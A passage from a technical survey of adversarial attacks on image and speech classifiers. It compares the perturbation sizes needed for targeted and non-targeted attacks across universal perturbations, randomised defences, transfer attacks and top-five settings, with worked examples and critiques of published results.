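The CIFAR-10 ratio is probably too high, because the 20% of images that the classifier already mislabels count as zero distance in the best case. Over the correctly labelled images alone, the best-case mean would be about 0.21. If the mislabelled images have average-case distances similar to the rest, the mean distance to a random label is roughly 1.6 times the mean distance to the nearest one, rather than 1.9 times.

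The ratio can mislead when its two distances come from different solvers, as DeepFool's results show. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's non-targeted examples were farther away on average than Carlini and Wagner's worst-case targeted ones. Exact minimum distances could never be in that order, so the excess is search error. Dividing Carlini and Wagner's average-case targeted mean by DeepFool's mean would give 0.39, as if choosing a label reduced the distance. On ImageNet the same division gives about 1.05, which hides a threefold difference.

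Using one solver throughout doesn't remove the problem, because a ratio of two upper bounds can be too high or too low. A weak search probably inflates the ratio more often than it shrinks it, since the best case needs only one of the nine searches to go well, while the average includes every poor search and the worst case takes the poorest. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions on MNIST, the loss they later adopted gave mean perturbation sizes of 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 for the best, average and worst cases. A random label therefore required a perturbation 1.8 times as large as the nearest label did, compared with 1.3 times in their final attack. That attack adds several random starting points, which may account for part of the difference.

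How much more change a chosen label needs also depends on the norm. On ImageNet, the L0 attack changed 48 pixels on average in the best case, 410 for a random label and 5,200 for the least likely label, over 100 times the best case. In L∞ the means were 0.004, 0.006 and 0.01. Carlini and Wagner write that they can give an ImageNet image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of about 0.004. Their means support this for the non-targeted aim, but a random target needed 1.5 times that change on average.

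### Paired medians for six models

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, ran the same attacks with and without a target on six models. Their own attack starts from an image that already has an acceptable label, often far from the original, and moves along the decision boundary toward the original. These are its median L2 distances over 1,000 images:

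| Model | Dataset | Non-targeted | Targeted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | MNIST | 1.15 | 1.70 | 1.5 |
| Provable defence | MNIST | 1.62 | 2.31 | 1.4 |
| Defensive distillation | MNIST | 1.07 | 2.05 | 1.9 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 1.16 | 1.6 |
| No defence (ResNet-50) | ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.40 | 3.1 |
| Logit pairing | ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 0.09 | 0.51 | 5.7 |

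Logit pairing is adversarial training that also pushes the logits of an image and its attacked version to be similar. Each ratio is one median divided by another, so it may differ from the ratio for a typical image.

The four models with ten labels have ratios between 1.4 and 1.9, close to Carlini and Wagner's. Both ImageNet models are well above that.

On MNIST, the adversarially trained model has a larger non-targeted median than the distilled one (1.15 against 1.07) but a smaller targeted median (1.70 against 2.05). Researchers therefore cannot use a fixed ratio between the two medians to infer targeted robustness from non-targeted results.

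Search error sometimes cancels out of the ratio. On the adversarially trained MNIST model, Carlini and Wagner's attack gave medians of 3.24 non-targeted and 4.79 targeted, nearly three times those in the table, yet the ratio was again about 1.5. The error didn't cancel on the logit-pairing model, where the ratio was 3.9 with DDN and 7.0 with Carlini and Wagner's attack.

With Brendel and colleagues' attack, targeted perturbations were 1.25 to 1.33 times as large as non-targeted ones in L0 and L1 on all four ten-label models. On the logit-pairing model, they were about 48 times as large in L0. The L∞ results can't be compared this way because they report accuracy at a fixed limit on perturbation size, and that limit was larger for targeted attacks.

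### Similar labels

ImageNet has 130 labels for dogs and other canines. A photograph of one breed is likely to be close to the regions the classifier assigns to several other breeds, while a label drawn at random from the whole list is usually unrelated. This may be one reason the ratio is larger on ImageNet.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined which wrong labels adversarial examples receive. They took 19,025 images that seven networks all classified correctly, built adversarial examples on one network and tested them on another. Of the 289,244 examples that fooled the other network, about 71% received one of the five labels that network had ranked highest for the original image, though the count they print, 215,717, would be nearly 75%. One of the five is the correct label, so each of these examples received one of only four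 wrong labels, out of 999 possible.

About 85% of the adversarial examples made from canine photographs received another canine label, compared with 13% if wrong labels were drawn at random. Of the examples made from photographs with one of the 13 feline labels, 51% received another feline label, compared with about 1% at random.

These examples were not minimal. The PGD attacks had an L∞ budget of 38/255, and Carlini and Wagner's attack ran with a confidence of κ = 20. Both settings were chosen to make the examples transfer. The shares therefore show which labels large perturbations tend to produce, which is only indirect evidence about the nearest label.

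A similar pattern appears when the attacker has full access to the model. Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, ran non-targeted PGD on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier then labeled over 40% of the dog images as cats and over 40% of the cat images as dogs. An even spread over the nine wrong labels would give about 11% each. Hou, Han and Li call classes that are often confused with each other hard-class pairs.

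They explain the pattern by the gradient of cross-entropy, which weights each wrong label by its current probability. The last layer of a network computes each logit as the product of a weight vector w_j and the network's internal representation h of the image. With p_j for the probability of label j, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to h is

Σ_{j≠y} p_j (w_j − w_y).

If a dog image has probability 0.02 for "cat" and 0.0001 for "truck", the pull toward "cat" has 200 times the weight of the pull toward "truck". Hou and colleagues omit the term w_y from their lemma, but their conclusion still holds when the term is included.

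They conclude from this that non-targeted attacks "are actually targeted". But the attacker hasn't chosen the label and would accept another, though the label is often predictable. A cross-entropy attack also favours probable labels even when a less probable one is nearer, so a large share of dogs being misclassified as cats doesn't prove that "cat" is the nearest label for those dogs. Giving extra weight to hard-class pairs during training lowered the share of dogs misclassified as cats to 30.6%.

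If labels similar to the original are near, unlikely ones should be far, and other labels may lie in between. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) tries to recover an image's correct label by attacking the adversarial example again, without a target. This works if the correct label is the nearest alternative. The paper tests the defence on examples aimed at the second to fifth most probable labels. It predicts that recovery becomes harder as the rank falls, because targeted examples usually lie farther from the original and a third label's region can separate them from the correct one.

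### Does the cost fall at higher resolution?

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how image resolution affects the size of the perturbation needed to produce a chosen label. They shrank the same photographs to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, the number of input values n rises from 12,288 to 480,000. Earlier comparisons across resolutions mostly used different datasets, such as MNIST and ImageNet, which also differ in content and number of labels.

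They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 synthetic images, and the classifier must say which of ten image generators made each one.

For each dataset and resolution, they trained four architectures: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI. Each came in four versions, one with no defence and one each with adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and a denoising step. This made 192 networks in all.

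The attack was a form of PGD with a budget too large to restrict the search. It took small steps until the image had an acceptable label. The size of each change was its mean squared error (MSE), the squared L2 distance divided by n, and the recorded figure was the MSE within which 90% of the attacks succeeded.

The table gives the targeted threshold divided by the non-targeted one for the most robust model at each resolution. The L2 ratio, in brackets, is the square root of this ratio, because n is the same for both thresholds.

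| Dataset | Target | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | average | 3.82 (1.95) | 3.32 (1.82) | 2.17 (1.47) | 2.25 (1.50) |
| VegSeed | hardest | 6.25 (2.50) | 4.50 (2.12) | 2.97 (1.72) | 3.15 (1.77) |
| Food-30 | average | 3.56 (1.89) | 3.17 (1.78) | 2.92 (1.71) | 2.63 (1.62) |
| Food-30 | hardest | 5.46 (2.34) | 5.00 (2.24) | 4.15 (2.04) | 4.41 (2.10) |
| ResynthDB | average | 3.46 (1.86) | 2.27 (1.51) | 2.52 (1.59) | 3.90 (1.97) |
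| ResynthDB | hardest | 6.46 (2.54) | 3.41 (1.85) | 3.71 (1.93) | 6.48 (2.55) |

"Hardest" refers to the one target class that is hardest over the whole dataset, whereas Carlini and Wagner's worst case takes the farthest label for each image.

The L2 ratios for an average target are between about 1.5 and 2, in line with the other results for classifiers with few labels. On VegSeed and Food-30, they are lower at 400 pixels than at 64. On ResynthDB, they fall and then rise to slightly above where they started. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to numerical fluctuations, because the perturbations there are extremely small.

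The ratio may also change because the most robust model changes. On ResynthDB, that model was a MobileNet at 64 and 128 pixels, an EfficientNet at 256 and the CLIP-based classifier at 400, so the ratio rises exactly where the model changes. On VegSeed, the model changed between 64 and 128 pixels. Food-30 is the only dataset where one combination, ResNet-50 with adversarial training, was the most robust at every resolution. Its average-target ratio fell with each increase in resolution. This is the clearest evidence for a resolution effect, but it comes from one architecture on one dataset.

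The ratio of thresholds can also differ from the ratios for individual images. Suppose one image has a non-targeted distance of 1 and a targeted distance of 4, and another has distances of 4 and 5. Covering both images takes a non-targeted threshold of 4 and a targeted threshold of 5, a ratio of 1.25, although the first image's own ratio is 4. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tuned the step size for non-targeted attacks but fixed it for targeted ones, which may have made the targeted thresholds, and so the ratios, too large.

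They also report that the absolute gap between the two thresholds shrinks as resolution rises, which is true of MSE but not of L2 distance. On Food-30, the L2 gap nearly doubles, as the non-targeted threshold rises from about 1.97 to 5.21 and the targeted one from about 3.71 to 8.46. Dividing by n is still reasonable, because it corrects for the growth of L2 with image size. At 400 pixels, the Food-30 thresholds mean that each colour value typically changes by about 1.9 brightness levels out of 255 without a target and 3.1 with one.

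### A theorem for high dimensions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove a theorem under which the extra perturbation needed to reach a chosen label, relative to that of a non-targeted attack, should vanish as n grows. The theorem extends a result by Shafahi and colleagues on non-targeted attacks. Both rely on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. If a set fills at least half the volume of the cube [0, 1]ⁿ of all possible images, the points farther than ε from it in L2 distance fill at most e^(−πε²) of the cube.

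The theorem makes two assumptions. Every decision region must fill at least a share V₀ of the cube, where V₀ doesn't depend on n. And the images of each class must be spread out enough that their probability density never exceeds some bound U. Then an image of that class can reach any target label t with an MSE of at most

γ · (1 + √(ln(1/V₀) / (πnγ)))²

with probability at least 1 − U·e^(−πnγ). Shafahi and colleagues' result gives a similar probability for a non-targeted attack with an MSE of γ, so the factor after γ is the overhead for choosing the label.

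The difficulty is that a target region usually fills less than half the cube, so concentration doesn't apply to it directly. The proof first enlarges the region:

1. Take r slightly larger than √(ln(1/V₀)/π), and consider the points farther than r from the target region. If they filled half the cube, concentration would leave less than V₀ of the cube farther than r from them. But the whole target region lies there, and it fills at least V₀. So they fill less than half.
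2. The points within r of the target region therefore fill more than half the cube. By concentration, all but e^(−πε²) of the cube lies within r + ε of the target region.
3. Since the density is at most U, an image of the class falls in the remaining part with probability at most U·e^(−πε²).
4. Setting ε = √(nγ) and dividing (r + ε)² by n gives the bound.

(The bound that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state has a factor of 2 before the square root, which their proof doesn't need.)

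With n = 480,000 and V₀ = 0.01, the overhead is about 1.4 at γ = 10⁻⁴ and about 7.5 at γ = 10⁻⁶, or factors of about 1.2 and 2.7 in L2. Typical thresholds in the experiments lie in this range of γ, so even 480,000 dimensions don't guarantee a small overhead.

The theorem's L2 guarantee for a chosen label is the non-targeted guarantee plus a constant r, which does not depend on resolution and is about 1.21 for V₀ = 0.01. For a fixed γ, the L2 distance √(nγ) grows with n, so the relative overhead shrinks toward zero. On Food-30, however, the measured L2 gap between targeted and non-targeted examples grew from about 1.7 to 3.2.

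This is consistent with the theorem, which compares two guarantees rather than the distances themselves. The actual non-targeted distance can be far below its guarantee. Suppose label 3 fills the half of the cube where x₂ ≥ 0.5, and labels 1 and 2 share the other half in alternating stripes along x₁, each 0.001 wide. Suppose also that the images of class 1 are spread evenly over the stripes of label 1. Every region fills at least about a quarter of the cube and the density is bounded, so both assumptions hold. An image of class 1 is at most 0.0005 from label 2, but on average 0.25 from label 3. Thinner stripes make the ratio arbitrarily large, in any number of dimensions.

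### The density assumption

The experiments in the same paper undermine the assumption that U is bounded. If all images of a class lie in a box of volume v, their density must be at least 1/v somewhere in the box. So a single bound on U can hold in every dimension only if the classes don't shrink into ever smaller parts of the cube as the dimension grows.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by fitting a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most. They describe the box's volume v by a rate λ, where v = e^(−λn). λ rose with resolution on all three datasets, whereas it would have fallen toward zero as n grew if the volume had stayed roughly constant. The VegSeed average rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. At that higher resolution, Food-30 reached 2.27 and ResynthDB 2.70.

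With U at least e^(λn), the theorem's lower bound on the probability can be positive only if γ is greater than λ/π. For Food-30 at 96 × 96 pixels, this requires an MSE above 0.72, whereas replacing any image with uniform mid-grey gives an MSE of at most 0.25. At the values of γ found in the experiments, the bound is far below zero, so it gives no information about the probability.

The values of λ are rough estimates. A box around fewer images than dimensions has no volume, so the researchers had to generate at least 30,000 altered copies per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. But at γ = 10⁻⁴, the guarantee is meaningful only if λ is below about 0.0003, which is thousands of times smaller than the estimates. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues draw this conclusion about their non-targeted result, and it also applies to their targeted result, which contains the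 same U.

The small boxes also weaken the case for V₀. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier must give each label a non-negligible share of the cube. But if real images occupy only a tiny part of the cube, a classifier can label them all correctly and still give almost all of the rest, which is mostly random noise, to a single label. If V₀ shrinks like e^(−λn), ln(1/V₀) grows in proportion to n, and for a fixed γ the overhead no longer falls as the dimension rises. The decline measured on Food-30 therefore needs another explanation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effects of resolution come from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the design of the networks.

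## Settings in which the equality fails or changes

The smallest targeted distance equals the non-targeted distance when there is one input, one deterministic classifier that the attacker knows, and a finite list of labels. Many attacks do not meet all of these conditions. In some cases the minimum over targets still equals the non-targeted distance, but it covers far more targets than the K − 1 wrong labels. In other cases the two distances are related only by an inequality.

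### One change for many inputs

Someone who puts a patterned transparent sticker on a camera lens can't adapt the pattern to each scene. This attacker needs a universal perturbation, a single change v that makes the classifier fail on most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, state the aim as two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

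Here ξ limits the size of the change, and δ is the share of images whose label the change may fail to alter. Any new label counts as a success, so the attack is non-targeted.

Suppose first that v must work on every one of m inputs x₁, …, x_m. Each input can end up with its own wrong label, so v produces a list of labels s = (s₁, …, s_m). If u_s is the size of the smallest change that produces the list s, the non-targeted universal distance is

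u = min of u_s over all lists with sᵢ ≠ yᵢ for every i.

The proof is the same as for a single input, but with lists of wrong labels, one per input, in place of single labels. There are (K − 1)ᵐ such lists, or about 3.5 billion for ten images and ten labels. A targeted universal attack sends every input to the same label t, so it covers only the lists that repeat one label. If u_t is its smallest change, and t is a wrong label for every input, the equality weakens to u ≤ u_t.

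The gap can be large. Take a classifier whose input is a single number:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| below 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 5 | 2 |
| above 5 and below 11 | 1 |
| 11 to just below 13 | 3 |
| 13 and above | 2 |

The inputs a = 0 and b = 10 both have the correct label 1. Adding 1 to both changes the label of a to 2 and the label of b to 3. Changing both labels to 2 requires adding 3, and no number added to both inputs changes both labels to 3.

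| Label of a | Label of b | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | impossible |

The non-targeted universal distance is therefore 1, and the smallest targeted one is 3.

A universal change cannot be smaller than the largest non-targeted distance among the inputs, and it may have to be larger. If b's nearest wrong label began at 9 instead of 11, adding 1 would change a's label and subtracting 1 would change b's, but neither would change both.

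When a single perturbation is allowed to fail on some inputs, the attacker also chooses which ones. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) notes that there is no natural cutoff for how many inputs a perturbation must fool to be universal. A targeted attack on a varied dataset must be allowed some failures, because the target label is correct for images that already belong to the target class. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, also require the perturbation to keep working after a rotation, a rescaling or a shift in contrast, such as weather might cause on a sticker. Each image can then have a different wrong label for each transformation.

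Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build v by going through a set of images. Whenever x + v still has the original label of x, their algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that moves x + v across a border. It adds this change to v and shrinks v if its size exceeds ξ. The equality applies to each of these steps, which is a non-targeted problem for one image, but not to the accumulated v, which the algorithm does not minimise. With an L∞ limit of 10 brightness levels out of 255, the final v changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new images on six ImageNet networks.

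### The labels that universal perturbations produce

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that such a change moved most images to a few "dominant labels", although in principle it could scatter them over hundreds of wrong labels. The algorithm does not require this concentration, and they suggest that the dominant labels occupy large regions of the input space. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), a later study with almost the same title, also found dominant labels on a smaller dataset, VOC2012. In that study, images tended to receive another label from their own category. For example, cats were labeled as dogs.

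Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, measured the concentration on nine ImageNet networks. Their attack uses no labels at all. It makes the network's last internal representation of each changed image as unlike the original's as possible. The table gives five of the networks (DeiT-S is a vision transformer, and the others are convolutional):

| Network | Images whose label changed | Images with the commonest label | Images with one of the five commonest |
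|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 98% | 35% | 61% |
| ResNet-50 | 96% | 51% | 92% |
| DeiT-S | 83% | 64% | 74% |
| GoogLeNet | 92% | 82% | 84% |
| VGG16 | 98% | 93% | 96% |

Before the attack, each label accounts for about 0.1% of the images. After it, the most common label on all nine networks was the one the network gives to the perturbation alone. This suggests that the network responds mainly to the perturbation rather than the photograph. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from targeted perturbations, which produced markedly more confident class predictions in the networks' internal layers than clean images did.

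On VGG16, then, a non-targeted universal attack comes close to being a targeted one. Ye and colleagues also ran a targeted universal attack on this network. When they targeted brain coral, the dominant label, 93.7% of images received that label. For ten other targets, the rate was between 73% and 84%, with a mean of 79%. The non-targeted attack changed 98.5% of labels within the same limit, so the targeted rate was about 5 percentage points lower for the best target and 19 lower for a typical one.

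Some of that loss may come from the search method, since for one of the ten targets, an older attack, DF-UAP, succeeded on only 24% of images, while Ye and colleagues' attack succeeded on 77%. On AlexNet, the freedom to use different labels matters more, since over a third of the images received labels outside the five most common.

### Classifiers with random outputs

Some defences make a classifier random, for instance by adding fresh noise to every input. The same input x′ can then get different labels on different occasions. If label t comes up with probability p_t(x′), the probability of an error is the sum over the wrong labels:

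P(error at x′) = Σ_{t≠y} p_t(x′)

Suppose that at x′ the correct label has probability 0.4 and three wrong labels have probability 0.2 each. An error then has probability 0.6, so x′ is good enough for an attacker who wants at least an even chance of some error, but not for one who wants an even chance of a particular wrong label.

A distance now needs a threshold τ. Let d(x, τ) be the size of the smallest change that makes the probability of an error at least τ, and d_t(x, τ) the size of the smallest that makes the probability of label t at least τ. If label t alone reaches τ, so does the total. Conversely, if the K − 1 wrong labels together reach τ, at least one of them has probability τ/(K − 1) or more. The equality therefore becomes a pair of bounds:

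min over t of d_t(x, τ/(K − 1)) ≤ d(x, τ) ≤ min over t of d_t(x, τ)

With two labels the bounds coincide. With more labels they can be far apart.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) treats a randomised classifier as a random draw from a collection of classifiers. The example above could come from five equally likely classifiers, where two label x′ correctly and the other three each give it a different wrong label. The equality holds for each classifier separately, but the attacker must choose x′ before the draw. The problem therefore resembles finding a universal perturbation, with many classifiers in place of many inputs.

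An attacker who can submit the same input repeatedly may need only one error. In the example, five independent tries produce at least one error with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, and a particular wrong label at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. After 21 tries, the probability of getting that label also reaches 99%. With unlimited tries the equality holds again, because the attacker can eventually get any label that has nonzero probability, and an error has nonzero probability exactly when some wrong label does.

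### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces the single random answer with a vote. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) gives the definition, which comes from Cohen and colleagues (2019). The smoothed classifier G returns the label that a base classifier F most often gives to x plus normally distributed noise e:

G(x) = the label c with the highest P(F(x + e) = c), where e ~ N(0, σ²I)

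For a given input these probabilities are fixed numbers, so G always returns the same label, given a rule for ties. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) describes the smoothed classifier as deterministic for this reason. The proof therefore applies to G, and its non-targeted distance again equals its smallest targeted distance. In the example with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, G returns the correct label, so x′ is not an adversarial example for G, targeted or non-targeted, even though a single noisy run returns a wrong label 60% of the time.

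Smoothing also comes with a guarantee. Cohen and colleagues proved that G keeps the label y under every change whose L2 size is below

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_t)),

where t is the runner-up and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The same reasoning, applied to any other wrong label, gives a lower bound on that label's targeted distance. If the correct label has probability 0.7 and the wrong ones have 0.2, 0.08 and 0.02, the bounds are 0.68σ, 0.96σ and 1.29σ. The smallest of them is also the bound on the non-targeted distance, so the guarantees follow the same rule as the distances.

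In practice a system has to estimate the vote from a limited number of noisy runs, so its output is still somewhat random. With the probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, a vote over 100 runs goes wrong roughly 1% of the time, so a hundred repeated queries would more likely than not produce at least one error. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) tested an attacker who repeats the query against ordinary smoothing, which draws fresh noise for each prediction, and against a version that reuses the same noise every time. Ordinary smoothing was less robust in every comparison, including the one with 100 runs per vote, and its accuracy fell as the attacker made more tries. The version with fixed noise is deterministic, so the equality holds exactly for it.

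Randomness can still hinder the search for an adversarial example. Dong and colleagues found that randomised defences were generally more robust to attacks that rely on feedback from queries. Such attacks use the answers to work out which changes help, and noise makes the answers less informative. Repeating a query helps an attacker who already has a promising input.

### A model the attacker doesn't know

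An attacker who can't inspect a model, called the victim, can build an adversarial example on a substitute model and submit it to the victim. The equality holds for each model separately, but their nearest labels and distances may differ, so an exact solution for the substitute may not change the victim's label.

Suppose the substitute is the linear classifier used earlier, with logits z₁ = 2, z₂ = x₁ + 1 and z₃ = 4x₂, and the victim has

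z₁ = 2, z₂ = 4x₁ + 1, z₃ = 2.5x₂.

The substitute and the victim both correctly classify (0, 0) as label 1. The nearest wrong label is 3 for the substitute, at a distance of 0.5, and 2 for the victim, at a distance of 0.25. Moving the input to (0, 0.51) changes the substitute's label to 3 but leaves the victim's at 1, even though the move is just over twice the victim's non-targeted distance. At (0.3, 0.6), the substitute returns label 3 and the victim returns label 2, so this input succeeds against the victim as a non-targeted attack but fails as an attack targeting label 3.

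One input fools two K-class models if they output any of the (K − 1)² pairs of wrong labels, whereas a targeted attack requires both models to output the target label t.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) was the first study of whether targeted examples keep their target labels on other networks. It used 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all classified correctly. Very small changes fooled the network they were built on but transferred poorly, so the study allowed larger ones, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 brightness levels out of 255. Non-targeted examples then fooled the other networks in 61% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of networks. Targeted examples from existing methods "almost never transfer with their target labels", but a large proportion did when the examples were built on several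 networks at once.

Liu and colleagues made the targeted task harder by choosing target labels far in meaning from the correct one. They also report that, along a fixed direction, the perturbation sizes that fool a network can form several separate intervals. To find the smallest size that transfers, they therefore stepped through the sizes one by one instead of using binary search.

Recent attacks do much better, but the gap remains. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested five attacks under both aims. All five transform the image before computing each gradient, which makes the result depend less on the details of one network. The substitute was ResNet-50, the test set had 1,000 images, and the L∞ limit was 16/255. The table averages success over the seven undefended victims:

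| Attack | Transformation of the image | Non-targeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| STM | mixes it with a restyled copy | 79% | 15% |
| DeCoWA | warps it elastically | 82% | 26% |
| BSR | shuffles and rotates its blocks | 84% | 27% |
| L2T | learns which transformations to combine | 85% | 78% |
| OPS | applies random operators and noise | 96% | 24% |

Four of the five attacks lose most of their success when the victim must return one particular label. The targeted attacks ran for 300 steps and the non-targeted ones for only 10, so a lack of steps is unlikely to explain the difference. The gap isn't inevitable, since L2T succeeded on 86% of images without a target and 84% with one when the victim was the vision transformer Swin. On the same victim, BSR fell from 85% to 29%.

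The best non-targeted attack need not be the best targeted one. Of the five attacks, OPS is the strongest without a target but only fourth with one. BFA, which weakens the internal features that matter most for recognising the original object, fooled Swin 82% of the time. Its targeted version produced the chosen label on only 5% of images on Swin and 25% on ResNet-50 itself. Removing evidence for the correct label can cause an error without determining which label replaces it.

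Success rates on defended networks are harder to interpret. On an adversarially trained network, BSR succeeds 45% of the time without a target and 0% with one. But even the weakest non-targeted attacks in the benchmark reach about 40% on that network, probably because Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image, including those the network gets wrong without an attack. If so, BSR raises the error rate by only a few percentage points. OPS is again an exception, with a targeted success rate of 45% on the same network.

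Universal perturbations are further evidence that networks differ in which labels are easy to reach. The nine networks that Ye and colleagues attacked had seven different dominant labels. Yet a perturbation made for one network often fools another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that one made for VGG-19 changed the labels of at least 53% of images on each of five other networks. Li and colleagues note that transfer can even occur between different kinds of algorithm, such as neural networks and decision trees.

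### Outputs without a short list of labels

A speech recogniser returns a sentence. Its "labels" are all possible transcripts, and if transcripts can have any length there are infinitely many. The equality survives with an infimum in place of the minimum:

d(x) = inf over s ≠ y of d_s(x),

where y is the correct transcript and s is any other. Both halves of the proof still work, but there may be no nearest target. If transcript number n lay at distance 1 + 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the non-targeted distance would be 1, and no transcript would be that close.

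A limit on length makes the list finite, but still too long to use. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, so an attacker can't run a targeted search for each one, as they can with ten image labels.

The non-targeted aim also becomes too easy to achieve. If the correct transcript is "turn off the light", then "turn of the light" already counts as wrong, though it would probably do no harm. A useful non-targeted aim therefore needs an error threshold θ. Error is commonly measured by the word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, inserted or deleted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The attacker's set of acceptable outputs then contains every transcript with a word error rate of at least θ.

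Raising θ shrinks this set and can therefore raise the distance. Suppose that only these three wrong transcripts are possible:

| Transcript | Word error rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| turn of the light | 25% | 0.1 |
| turn on the light | 25% | 0.3 |
| call the bank | 75% | 0.8 |

For the command "turn off the light", the non-targeted distance is 0.1 if the word error rate must reach at least 25%. If it must reach 50%, the distance is 0.8, more than the 0.3 needed for the targeted attack "turn on the light", which changes only one word in four. The non-targeted distance is guaranteed to be no larger than a targeted one only if the target meets the threshold. The error rate is also a poor measure of harm. "Turn on the light" reverses the command and "turn of the light" only misspells it, yet both have an error rate of 25%.

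Image segmentation, which gives every pixel its own label, raises the same problem. One wrong pixel makes the whole output wrong, so an attacker or evaluator must decide what share of the pixels has to change. With language models, there may also be no single correct output to compare with, because many answers to one request can be acceptable.

### Pushing the correct label out of the top five

Some systems show their five highest-ranked labels, and researchers often count an ImageNet prediction as correct if the true label is among them. A non-targeted attacker must then push the true label y out of the top five, so at least five wrong labels need higher logits than y. For a set S of five wrong labels, let o_S(x) be the size of the smallest change that lifts all five above y:

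o_S(x) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : z_t(x′) > z_y(x′) for every t in S }

The non-targeted top-five distance is the minimum of o_S(x) over all such sets. With 1,000 labels there are 999 wrong ones, and the number of ways to choose five of them is

(999 × 998 × 997 × 996 × 995) / 120 ≈ 8.2 trillion.

Each pairwise distance is the distance at which a single label overtakes y. A change that lifts five labels above y must be at least as large as the largest of their pairwise distances, so the top-five distance is at least the fifth-smallest of the 999 pairwise distances. It can be larger, as the same problem with the top two labels shows. In the three-label example with z₁ = 2, z₂ = x₁ + 1 and z₃ = 4x₂, the pairwise distances from (0, 0) are 1 for label 2 and 0.5 for label 3, so the lower bound for pushing label 1 out of the top two is 1. But both labels overtake label 1 only when x₁ > 1 and x₂ > 0.5,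 which takes an L2 change of √1.25, or about 1.12.

For a linear classifier, an attacker can also use the pairwise distances to rule out most of the sets. Once the attacker has found a successful change of size r, no set containing a label that needs a change of size r or more can improve on it. If only 12 labels can overtake y with a change smaller than r, 792 sets remain.

An attack on a neural network can avoid listing the sets by increasing the fifth-highest wrong logit minus z_y, which is positive exactly when y has left the top five. The gradient of this difference depends on which wrong label currently ranks fifth, so the search can miss a set of labels that would be easier to raise above y, just as an ordinary margin attack can pursue the leading wrong label when another would be easier to reach.

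Targeted success no longer implies non-targeted success if the targeted attacker only wants a chosen label to appear in the top five. For example, a classifier may already rank a photograph's correct label first and the target third. The targeted attack then needs no change to the photograph, while the non-targeted attack still has to make five labels overtake the correct one. The implication holds again if the targeted attacker names all five labels that must fill the top five and leaves out the correct label, y.

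## What each kind of attack shows about a model's security

Researchers disagree about which kind of attack is stronger. Carlini and Wagner call non-targeted attacks less powerful than targeted ones and leave them out of their evaluation. Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, reports that targeted attacks are "much weaker than untargeted attacks", citing Kurakin and colleagues' 2018 account of an attack competition.

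An attack's strength can mean how much control it gives the attacker over the model's output or how many inputs it breaks. Targeted attacks give more control because the attacker chooses the label. But within a fixed budget, an exact non-targeted attack breaks every input that an exact targeted attack breaks, and usually more.

### Why targeted attacks seemed to fail

Lindqvist tested Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 84.3% accuracy. With random targets, the attack left accuracy at 84.0%, while the non-targeted version lowered it to 8.5%. In Carlini and Wagner's own tests on CIFAR-10, the attack with random targets reached its target on every image, which would have reduced accuracy to zero.

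A larger distance to the target class can't explain why an unbounded attack fails, because the attack can change the image by any amount. Carlini and Wagner count a success however large the change, and in the extreme case an attacker can replace the image with a real picture of the target class. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, therefore treats such a failure as a sign that someone has applied the attack incorrectly. It recommends reporting the distances the attack needs, since the attack's success rate should always be 100%.

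Too little computation is also an unlikely cause. Lindqvist ran 1,000 iterations for each value of the constant c, and Carlini and Wagner found that this many iterations brought their optimiser within 5% of its best result 92% of the time.

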